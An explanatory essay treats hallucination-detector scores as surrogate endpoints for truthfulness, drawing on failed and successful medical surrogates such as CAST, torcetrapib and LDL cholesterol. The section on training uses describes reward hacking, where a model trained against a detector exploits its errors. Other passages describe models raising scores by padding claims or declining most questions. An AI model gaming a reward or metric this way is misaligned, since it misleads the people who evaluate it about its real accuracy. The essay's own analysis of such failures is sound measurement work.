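# Hallucination detector scores as surrogate endpoints for truthfulness

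## What a hallucination detector reports and what a surrogate endpoint is

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write fluent statements that are false or unsupported by their sources. A hallucination detector automatically rates how likely an answer, or a single claim in it, is to be false or unsupported. Detectors exist largely because checking by hand is expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short machine-written biographies, at a cost of about $4 each. A detector can check thousands of answers. Its average output over a set of answers, such as the share of claims it flags, is a detector score.

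Suppose a developer retrains a model, has the old and new versions answer the same questions, and runs a hallucination detector on both sets of answers. The detector flags 24.0% of the old version's claims and 14.8% of the new version's, so the developer announces that the new version is more truthful.

The two percentages describe the detector's output, but the announcement is about truth, so it is justified only if the two are connected. Medical researchers have long made the same kind of inference, and they use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a convenient measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. How well a detector's output tracks truth depends first on what the detector measures, and detectors measure quite different things.

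### Five families of detector

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | What the output directly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | A question and several answers to it from one model | A measure of how far the answers differ in meaning | The model's uncertainty |
| Source checking | A claim or summary, and a source text | A support score, usually from 0 to 1 | Support by that text |
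| Claim extraction and search | A long answer, and an encyclopedia or search engine | The share of claims with supporting evidence | Findability |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity as it writes | A probability for each word or word-piece | A pattern that accompanied earlier "hallucinated" labels |
| Language model as judge | A question and an answer | A verdict or a grade | The grader's opinion |

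Repeated sampling can help detect hallucinations because a model tends to give the same answer every time if it has learned a fact well, and different answers if it is making something up. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) compares sampled answers in this way, without using an outside source. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure the variation in meaning as a single quantity. They ask a model the same question ten times and put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. Semantic entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the clusters, where p is the share of answers in each cluster.

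Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. A model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Seven answers of one kind and three of the other would give an entropy of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30. The calculation uses no information about the drug itself, so a model that repeats a common misconception ten times also gets 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Entropy can also be high when the answers agree. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998", and the clustering step treated these as different answers.

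Source checkers need a second text to compare with. HHEM, a model from the company Vectara, takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns a number from 0 (the premise gives no support) to 1 (full support). In Vectara's demonstration, the premise "The capital of France is Berlin" and the hypothesis "The capital of France is Paris" get a score of 0.011. The detector flags the hypothesis even though it is true, a case Vectara calls "factual but hallucinated". This is the right result for a tool that checks whether a summary sticks to its documents. By the same logic, a summary that copies a false sentence from its documents should pass.

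*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small model that checks whether each sentence is supported, often against several documents. It counts a sentence as supported if any one document supports it, even if others disagree. Descriptions of these tools often conflate support with truth. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, for example, presents the HHEM score as a measure of "unsupported or false statements", although an unsupported statement can be true.

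Often there is no source text to check against, only a long answer to an open question. FActScore breaks the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them against a chosen reference, usually Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the reference supports, averaged over the prompts the model did not decline. Min and colleagues say they measure support by a source that readers trust, not whether a fact is "globally true or false". In their hand-labelled data, a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities counted as unsupported because Wikipedia mentioned no donations.

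SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added steps that rewrite vague claims and drop irrelevant ones. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) then limited extraction to claims that could in principle be checked, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. Its pipeline sends each claim to Google as a query, collects up to ten results, and has a language model decide whether they support the claim. This is slow; *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that a typical 14-sentence answer yields 23 claims and takes about 60 model or search calls and 100 seconds. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its primary metric, with OpenAI's GPT-5 for the steps that need a language model.

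In this family, "unsupported" can mean either that the evidence contradicts a claim or that it is inconclusive. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against their search results. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted 9. The other 135 were inconclusive, mostly because the results didn't address some part of the claim. Since contradictions were so rare, the team merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" category. That category would hold 144 of these claims, of which the search results contradicted 9, or about 6%. Some of the other 135 may well have been false, but the search results were not enough to tell.

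The share of supported claims also doesn't measure how much an answer covers. Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its FActScore by declining more questions or stating fewer facts. VeriScore counters this by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the supported share) and recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, a typical number of claims for the topic, and capped at 1. With K at 20, an answer that makes four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.2 and a combined score of 0.33. The developer in the example reported only the share of flagged claims, which doesn't correct for coverage.

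Probes use a language model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it writes each token (a word or piece of a word). Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, fitted a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at a late layer and converts it into a probability that the current token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. The score for a whole name is the highest probability among its tokens. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can run while the model is writing the answer.

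To train the probe's weights, Obeso and colleagues had another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, look up each name or date on the web and label it. They treated "insufficient information" as hallucinated. A probe trained on these labels learns whatever internal pattern goes with a failed search. That pattern may track the probed model's ignorance of the subject quite well, but the probe is still indirectly trained to predict whether a web search can confirm the name or date.

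The remaining family uses a language model to grade answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes versions in which the grader is either the model that wrote the answer or a different one. The grader may give a yes or no, a probability, or a choice among "incorrect", "uncertain" and "correct", which the method converts to 0, 0.5 and 1. Some teams use panels of graders. FaithJudge, from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, gives its grader human-annotated examples of hallucinations as a guide. Without documents or a search engine, a grader has only what it learned in training, which can include the same falsehoods that the graded model learned. Some methods in the other families also use graders. A language model makes the final judgment in VeriScore, and another supplied the labels for the probes of Obeso and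 colleagues.

### Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints

Blood pressure is a biomarker. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), uses the term for a defined characteristic that indicates a biological process or a response to an intervention. A biomarker is "not a measure of how an individual feels, functions, or survives". Patients care about those things, and in a trial of a blood pressure drug the outcome that matters is whether people have strokes.

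A surrogate endpoint is a measure used in place of the true outcome to decide whether an intervention works. The glossary of OMERACT, an initiative on outcome measures in clinical trials, gives the example of judging a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of strokes. Strokes take a long time to occur and most patients in a trial never have one, so a trial that counts them needs many people and several years, whereas blood pressure responds much sooner.

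According to CISMeF, a French catalogue of health resources, using a biomarker as a surrogate requires naming the outcome it replaces, the class of treatment, and the patients and stage of disease. The claim "blood pressure is a valid surrogate" is incomplete without these details. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group also grades surrogates by evidence. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data to be validated. A validated surrogate has strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit to patients.

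These terms apply fairly directly to language models. Retraining is the intervention, and the old and new models are the two arms. An effect is the new arm's average minus the old arm's, so the effect on the detector score is 14.8 − 24.0, or −9.2 percentage points. The true outcome is factual quality as careful verification would establish it. In the announcement, the developer claims an effect on this outcome but has not measured one.

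High blood pressure helps to cause strokes, but flagging a claim does not make it false. A detector score is therefore closer to a rough measurement of the outcome than to one of its causes. This sometimes makes the substitution safer, but it still requires inferring an effect on truthfulness from an effect on the score.

### Flagging, comparing and training

How strong the connection between a detector's score and truthfulness must be depends on how the score is used. The least demanding use is flagging single answers. Bouchard and Chauhan set a threshold on a confidence score and send answers below it to a human reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues have the system decline the questions with the highest entropy, and Obeso and colleagues use their probes to stop an answer when the risk of hallucination looks high. Flagging works if, within one system, flagged answers are wrong more often than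 unflagged ones. A detector that is too strict on all answers is a minor problem, because the user can move the threshold. Similarly, a doctor can measure blood pressure to find patients at risk without taking a view on any particular drug.

To compare models, Vectara runs a public leaderboard on which they summarise more than 7,700 articles. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if its HHEM score is below 0.5, and ranks models by their share of hallucinated summaries. When it relaunched the leaderboard with this larger set of articles, Google's small Gemini-2.5-flash-lite led with a rate of 3.3%, while the newer Gemini-3-pro, a much stronger reasoner, had a rate of 13.6%. The hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. Vectara notes that a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, so it also publishes each model's answer rate.

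A change in how the detector errs is harder to see than a refusal. Song and colleagues found that claims too general to check, such as one about an unnamed "systematic review", tend to be rated inconclusive. A retrained model that names its sources more fully could therefore get fewer flags even if it is right no more often than before. This hardly matters for flagging within one system, but in a comparison it becomes part of the reported effect, and no choice of threshold is sure to remove it. Readers are seldom warned about this. For example, the news site Aigazine wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "makes far fewer mistakes than previous models", based on incorrect-claim rates from an AI grader with web access.

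The heaviest use of a detector score is as a training target. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examines five training methods, several of which build a detector into training. FLAME ranks a model's candidate answers to factual questions by the share of supported claims and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. FactAlign marks an answer as desirable when its SAFE score exceeds a threshold. FAITH uses semantic entropy, among other statistics, to estimate what the model knows, and makes the reward depend on that estimate.

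FactGRPO directly computes a reward whose main term is S/(1+T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number the evidence supports. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 gets 0.67 from this term, and one with 16 out of 20 gets 0.76, although the supported share is 80% in both. Training pushes the model toward whatever raises the reward, which here includes longer answers.

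The same pressure applies to a detector's mistakes. If it wrongly accepts some kind of false claim, training can make that kind of claim more common, and the resulting answers may be unlike any the detector was tested on. Raising a reward in ways that do not serve its purpose is called reward hacking. The developer's announcement does at least compare two systems. But if the same detector also supplied the reward during retraining, the fall from 24.0% to 14.8% is partly what the training was designed to produce. It is then weaker evidence of improved truthfulness than the same fall measured with a detector that was not used in training.

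## Markers that misled medicine and markers that worked

### Encainide and flecainide

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature ventricular beats, extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that patients with these beats have almost four times the risk of dying from cardiac causes. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats would save lives. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine all suppressed them well, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the three drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although nobody had yet tested whether they reduced deaths.

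The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in heart attack survivors who had six or more premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first gave each patient a drug openly and recorded the heartbeat. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, patients could be randomized only if the drug cut premature beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this first phase. A drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators then randomly assigned these patients to that drug or a placebo.

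This order of events makes the result unusually informative, because the bad outcome can't be blamed on patients whose arrhythmia the drug failed to suppress, as it could be in an ordinary trial. Every patient in CAST, whether on an active drug or placebo, had already shown the improvement doctors wanted, which kept the comparison fair.

*Preliminary report* (1989) lists 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

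Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor with a few patients on these drugs would have had little sign of trouble. The investigators could not explain the excess deaths. They later stopped the moricizine part of the trial too, because more patients were dying on the drug. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since applied CAST too broadly, to heart conditions that the trial did not cover.

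### Torcetrapib

People with more cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles have more heart attacks, and people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles have fewer. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL, so a drug that blocks CETP should lower LDL cholesterol and raise HDL cholesterol, and torcetrapib does both. Daniel Rader, senior author of the first published paper on torcetrapib, told the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* that there had been legitimate doubts about how much the drug would help, but that he had not expected it to increase deaths.

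In the ILLUMINATE trial, 7,533 patients at high cardiovascular risk took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and 7,534 took atorvastatin with a placebo. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and their LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9% (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*). The investigators had planned to follow patients for about four and a half years, but stopped after a median of 550 days on the advice of the trial's safety board. By then, 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 in the placebo group (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019, *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*). Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, had occurred in 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0%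 of those on placebo.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt. The rise in blood pressure does not explain the deaths well. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) describes a follow-up analysis in which 1.5% of patients with little or no rise in pressure had died, compared with 0.9% of those with a larger rise. Deaths from cancer and infection were also more common on torcetrapib.

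Barter and colleagues did not determine the mechanism. A later review, *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, identifies effects unrelated to CETP as the most likely cause, partly because torcetrapib has similar side effects in animals that lack CETP.

Three other CETP inhibitors reached large trials without torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure. They make it possible to judge HDL cholesterol as a marker with less interference from side effects. Armitage and colleagues give these results for the four drugs:

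| Drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Major cardiovascular events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | Up 72% | Down 25% | 6.2%, against 5.0% without it |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | Up about 25% | No effect | 8.3%, against 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | Up 132% | Down 37% | 12.9%, against 12.8% |
| Anacetrapib | About 30,000 | About doubled | Non-HDL cholesterol down 17 mg/dl | 9% fewer over four years |

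Evacetrapib more than doubled patients' HDL cholesterol but did not reduce cardiovascular events. A low HDL level still helps doctors identify patients at risk, but raising it with a drug seems to do little to protect the heart.

### Sodium fluoride

Higher bone density is a plausible sign that an osteoporosis drug prevents fractures, because the disease thins bones and makes them break easily. Sodium fluoride stimulates bone formation and increases density more than other drugs of its time. According to *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*, eight European regulators had approved it before a placebo-controlled trial cast doubt on whether it prevented fractures.

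Riggs and colleagues ran that trial for four years in 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous vertebral fractures. Half took fluoride and half took a placebo, and all took calcium. With fluoride, median bone density rose by 35% in the lower spine and by 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, but fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone. The women on fluoride had 163 new vertebral fractures and those on placebo had 136, a difference that could be due to chance. The women on fluoride also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, compared with 24 among those on placebo.

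Riggs and colleagues concluded that the new bone was denser but more brittle. Haguenauer, Welch and Shea (2000), in *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures*, pooled the fluoride trials and also found that fluoride made spines denser without reducing vertebral fractures. At higher doses, patients had more fractures outside the spine.

The density scans correctly showed that the spine gained mineral. Density had been a reasonable guide to strength in untreated bone, but fluoride changed the relation between the two. A hallucination detector could fail in the same way if retraining a model made its claims more specific but no truer.

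### Why a good correlate can be a bad surrogate

Fleming and DeMets describe several ways a marker can correlate with an outcome and still fail as a substitute for it. The simplest is that the marker plays no part in how the disease causes harm. Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. In a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Fleming explained that doctors can raise the CD4 count late in pregnancy with a drug called interleukin-2, but that doing so does not affect transmission.

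A disease may also do harm through several causal paths, only one of which runs through the marker. Judged by the marker, a drug that acts only on that path will look better than it is, and one that acts only on the other paths will look useless. This second error nearly happened with interferon gamma, a treatment for children with chronic granulomatous disease, whose immune cells engulf bacteria but can't kill them. The investigators first planned a short trial that would measure only bacterial killing and a related chemical marker, but then redesigned it to run long enough to count serious infections. The drug cut the rate of these infections by 70% and had no detectable effect on either marker, so the short trial would have led them to discard an effective treatment.

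Fleming and DeMets think the most plausible explanation is usually that the drug has other effects, which the marker doesn't measure. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of early cholesterol treatments, including diets, hormones and drugs called fibrates. On average, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. The marker correctly predicted the benefit to the heart but gave no information about deaths from other causes.

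Fleming and DeMets offer their explanations of particular failures as speculation, because even in hindsight nobody fully understands the causal paths involved. For sodium fluoride and the arrhythmia drugs, more than one explanation is plausible. This makes it hard to rule out such failures in advance by reasoning about mechanisms.

In kidney disease, a strong correlation between a marker and survival proved misleading. Patients with kidney failure often have a low hematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, and a drug called Epogen raises it. Investigators compared a standard dose with a higher dose meant to raise hematocrit to normal. In the trial data, each 10-point increase in hematocrit went with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points on average, so death rates should have been at least 25% lower. Fleming told the Institute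 of Medicine that death rates were instead 30% higher. He attributed the excess partly to blood clots.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. Developers usually validate detectors by checking that flagged answers are wrong more often than unflagged ones. The hematocrit data would have passed an equivalent check, since patients with higher values did die less often. But this check doesn't test whether the intervention changes the outcome in some way that the marker doesn't measure.

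### LDL cholesterol

LDL cholesterol has a much better record, although that record took a long time to establish. The early treatments lowered cholesterol only slightly and did not reduce total deaths. The first major trial to show a strong effect on deaths tested the statin simvastatin in Scandinavian patients with angina or a previous heart attack. Fleming and DeMets report that cholesterol fell by 25% and total deaths by 30%. They still thought it unsafe to judge a new drug by its effect on cholesterol alone.

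Later trials established how much benefit to expect from a given reduction in LDL cholesterol. According to *Randomized Evaluation of the Effects of Anacetrapib through Lipid-modification (REVEAL)*, lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L (about 40 mg/dl) for four to five years reduces coronary events and strokes by about a fifth, and larger reductions in LDL prevent more of these events. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between patients' cholesterol levels and their heart attacks, because it uses randomized comparisons to link the size of a drug's effect on the marker to the size of its effect on the outcome.

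The relation also holds beyond statins. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that genetic variants mimicking other LDL-lowering drugs, such as ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors, lower cardiovascular risk by a similar amount for each unit of LDL reduction, and that LDL-lowering drugs reduce risk by about 22% per mmol/L. At that rate, the 17 mg/dl reduction with anacetrapib (0.44 mmol/L) should have prevented about 10% of events. It prevented 9%, so its effect on LDL and similar particles is enough to explain the benefit, leaving little to attribute to HDL.

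The same calculation fails badly for torcetrapib. Compared with atorvastatin alone, it lowered LDL by about 22 mg/dl, or 0.58 mmol/L, which should have prevented about 13% of events over several years. Instead, the risk rose by 25%. Niacin also lowers LDL, but *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* reports that adding it to a statin did not reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths in two large trials.

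Fleming calls it "bridging" when a surrogate validated on some drugs is used to judge a drug that works differently. With LDL, bridging has worked for several classes of drug and failed for others, and before torcetrapib's outcome trial there was no reliable way to tell whether it would work for that drug. The equivalent for detectors would be to validate a score on models that differ in, for example, their prompts, and then use it to judge a new training method.

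### HIV viral load and colon cancer recurrence

Early HIV trials relied heavily on the CD4 count. Fleming and DeMets summarise 16 large trials, in 8 of which treatment reduced progression to AIDS or death. The CD4 count improved significantly in 7 of those 8 trials, but it also improved in 6 of the 8 in which treatment did not help. In the Concorde trial, patients without symptoms who started the drug zidovudine immediately kept higher CD4 counts than those who deferred it. Over three years, 95 patients in the immediate group died, compared with 76 in the deferred group.

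Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, proved more dependable. It is closer to the cause of the illness, but Fleming and DeMets were still wary of it in 1996 because the new protease inhibitors lowered it substantially but only for a short time. Later in the 1990s, pooled analyses of trials linked larger and longer-lasting reductions to slower disease progression. Regulators have since accepted viral load as a surrogate endpoint for several classes of HIV drug that attack the virus at different points.

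Fleming told the Institute of Medicine in 2011 that viral load is probably a fairly reliable surrogate for AIDS-related illness and death if a treatment keeps the virus undetectable for a year in patients with CD4 counts below 150. But he considered its use in newly infected people, where the question is their long-term prognosis, much more complicated.

For colon cancer, the successful surrogate is disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Surgeons can remove a tumour found early, but the cancer returns in about half of patients whose lymph nodes contain it, so these patients also receive chemotherapy. Fleming described a meta-analysis of 18 randomized trials in which treatments that delayed or reduced recurrence had a proportionate effect on survival. The same kind of evidence supports LDL, and in both cases it applies to the type of treatment the trials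 tested.

Another marker, tumour shrinkage, failed in the same cancer at a later stage. In a meta-analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, tumours shrank substantially in 23% of patients who took fluorouracil with leucovorin and in 11% of those who took fluorouracil alone, but Fleming and DeMets report almost no difference in survival. Shrinkage was often partial or temporary, whereas a recurrence after surgery usually leads to death.

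Disease-free survival works well partly because it is close to the outcome it replaces, but that closeness also limits the time it saves. In Fleming's words, "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least." Similarly, in factual checking, an automated procedure that comes close to careful verification will be a safer substitute than a quick probe but will save less work.

### How regulators use surrogates

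The grades that the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group defines determine what kind of drug approval a surrogate can support. A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval without a trial that measures the outcome itself. A "reasonably likely" surrogate can support only accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions and fill an unmet need. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they don't. A candidate surrogate can't support either kind of approval, but it can help a company decide which drugs to test in a larger trial.

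According to Fleming, a marker in the middle grade, a "reasonably likely" surrogate, must do more than correlate with the outcome. It must capture the drug's effect on the main mechanism by which the disease does harm, and that effect must be large and lasting enough to predict a meaningful benefit. Few markers reach the top grade. Fleming's examples in 2011 were colon cancer recurrence and, for drugs that treat high blood pressure, blood pressure.

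A marker's grade applies only to a stated use, and it can change as evidence accumulates. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a surrogate for low-dose diuretics, which had reduced strokes and deaths in large trials. They warned against extending that acceptance to calcium channel blockers, which lacked such trials. By 2011 Fleming could cite many trials across antihypertensive drugs.

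Even an accepted marker reveals little about a drug's side effects. Doctors usually measure blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes by hemoglobin A1c, and companies sought full approval for rosiglitazone and muraglitazar based on their effects on it. Researchers later linked both drugs to a higher risk of death, stroke and heart attack. Fleming pointed out that relying on a surrogate weakens the evidence about safety as well as benefit, because trials that measure only a marker tend to be shorter and smaller.

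A confirmatory trial can catch a misleading marker after approval. The FDA conditionally approved flosequinan, a heart failure drug, because it improved patients' tolerance for exercise, and required a trial of its effect on deaths. The trial showed a 43% higher risk of death, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. The FDA also revoked its approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer. It had approved the drug because it delayed tumour progression, but the delay did not lead to longer survival.

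The overall record is mixed. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, in some cases based on another surrogate. Another 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were awaiting a decision. Several years after approval, patients and doctors often still lacked direct evidence of benefit. The drugs without such evidence may still have helped patients, since some trials were unfinished and others measured only a surrogate.

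Delay is itself a problem because patients keep taking the drug in the meantime. Final decisions on approvals tend to come sooner when the confirmatory trial is already under way, although the proportion of approvals that are upheld doesn't seem to change. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial start before it grants accelerated approval.

Researchers have also tried to make the use of surrogates easier to see. In 2024 an international group published extensions of CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting randomized trials, and SPIRIT, its counterpart for trial protocols. The extensions, CONSORT-Surrogate and SPIRIT-Surrogate, are for trials whose main endpoint is a surrogate. Under these extensions, investigators should state plainly that the endpoint is a surrogate, name the outcome it replaces, and give the evidence that effects on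 the surrogate predict effects on that outcome.

A developer could follow the same rules when announcing that flagged claims fell from 24.0% to 14.8%. The developer would name the detector, say what it checks (for instance, whether a web search supports each claim), and describe the retraining. The developer would also cite comparisons in which similar retraining lowered both this detector's score and the number of false claims found by careful verification. If no such comparisons existed, the developer would have to say so, and readers would know that the detector was still only a candidate surrogate for that use.

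## What counts as factual improvement and how well it can be measured

A developer who cites past comparisons to support a detector has to say which outcome those comparisons measured. For a blood pressure drug, the outcome is strokes, and doctors mostly agree on who has had one. "More truthful" is vaguer. A model that starts declining hard questions makes fewer false claims but also gives fewer correct answers, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it has improved. Until the developer defines the outcome, nobody can test whether a fall in flagged claims from 24.0% to 14.8% is a good substitute for it.

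### Candidate outcomes

The share of claims that are true is the closest match to the developer's score. As with FActScore, a model can raise it by stating fewer facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that writing one correct fact is much easier than writing 50 without a mistake.

Counting the true claims in each answer corrects for this, but padding raises the count. Amatya and colleagues found a biography from which VeriScore had extracted and credited two nearly identical claims that a woman was a community leader.

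True claims can also be irrelevant. When Chen and colleagues asked an early version of their model "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They note that a model could even recite the same accurate encyclopedia article in response to every question. Its answers would be useless despite containing a high number and a high share of true claims.

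Relevant claims also differ in importance. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Of these claims, 25% directly answered the question, 65% gave related information, and 9% had no direct bearing on it. When asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, one model wrongly answered that there is normally a fee. A score based only on the share of true claims would give that error the same weight as a wrong detail about hospital bills. The right answers to 46% of the questions can also change over time, so Niwa and colleagues judged every claim as of a stated date.

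For short questions with a single right answer, evaluators usually count correct answers instead of claims. They can divide by all the questions or only by those the model attempted, and the choice matters a lot when models decline to answer.

The outcome most like patient survival in a clinical trial is whether people who read the answers end up with true beliefs. This depends on the reader as well as the text, since a reader may doubt a false claim or check it. False claims also vary in how much harm they do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing the capacity of an elevator. Measuring beliefs would require experiments with readers, which are slower than checking claims. Careful verification of the text is therefore also a surrogate for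 the benefit to users, though a much closer one than a detector score.

### Guessing and declining

Kalai and colleagues first argued in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to hallucinate. Most popular benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess has some chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than declining.

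To see how this affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and declines to answer if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with some rows calculated from the reported scores.

| Measure | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Change |
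|---|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 1% | 30% | |
| Correct, out of all questions | 71% | 61% | Worse |
| Correct, out of attempted questions | 72% | 87% | Better |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 28% | 9% | Better |
| Correct minus wrong, in percentage points | 43 | 52 | Better |

For every 100 questions, the safeguard gives up 10 correct answers to avoid 19 wrong ones. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it, but it is worth having if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. The tradeoff was better with OpenAI's GPT-5, where the safeguard gave up 7 correct answers and avoided 30 wrong ones.

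OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

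Counting only attempted questions creates the opposite problem. Amatya and colleagues tested a released model from KnowRL, another of their five training methods, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on attempted questions was 5.7%, up from 2.0% for the model it started from. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and gave only 2 correct answers, down from 9.

Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should therefore answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty is 1, more than 75% if it is 3, and more than 90% if it is 9.

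When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where declining never helps, the researchers used a version that picked the better of two answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that these tests differ from ordinary use, because users rarely state a penalty.

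### Several measures or one weighted score

Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts and abstention rates alongside scores that take relevance into account. Readers would be unlikely to mistake the KnowRL model's 5.7% for progress if the 93% refusal rate were reported beside it. Separate figures also let readers apply their own priorities, which will differ between uses such as a medical service and a trivia game.

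But separate figures may disagree about which model is better, and a developer can then emphasise whichever looks best. A training method also usually needs a single number. The alternative is to combine the measures with stated weights. The full FactGRPO reward, which Chen and colleagues designed, adds two parts to its main term, S/(1 + T):

S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μQ

As before, S counts the supported claims and T counts all claims. Q is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The λ term rewards detail, and the μ term is meant to capture relevance and quality. Amatya and colleagues report that the released settings are λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. With those weights, relevance and quality together can add at most 0.1, while the main term can add almost 1.

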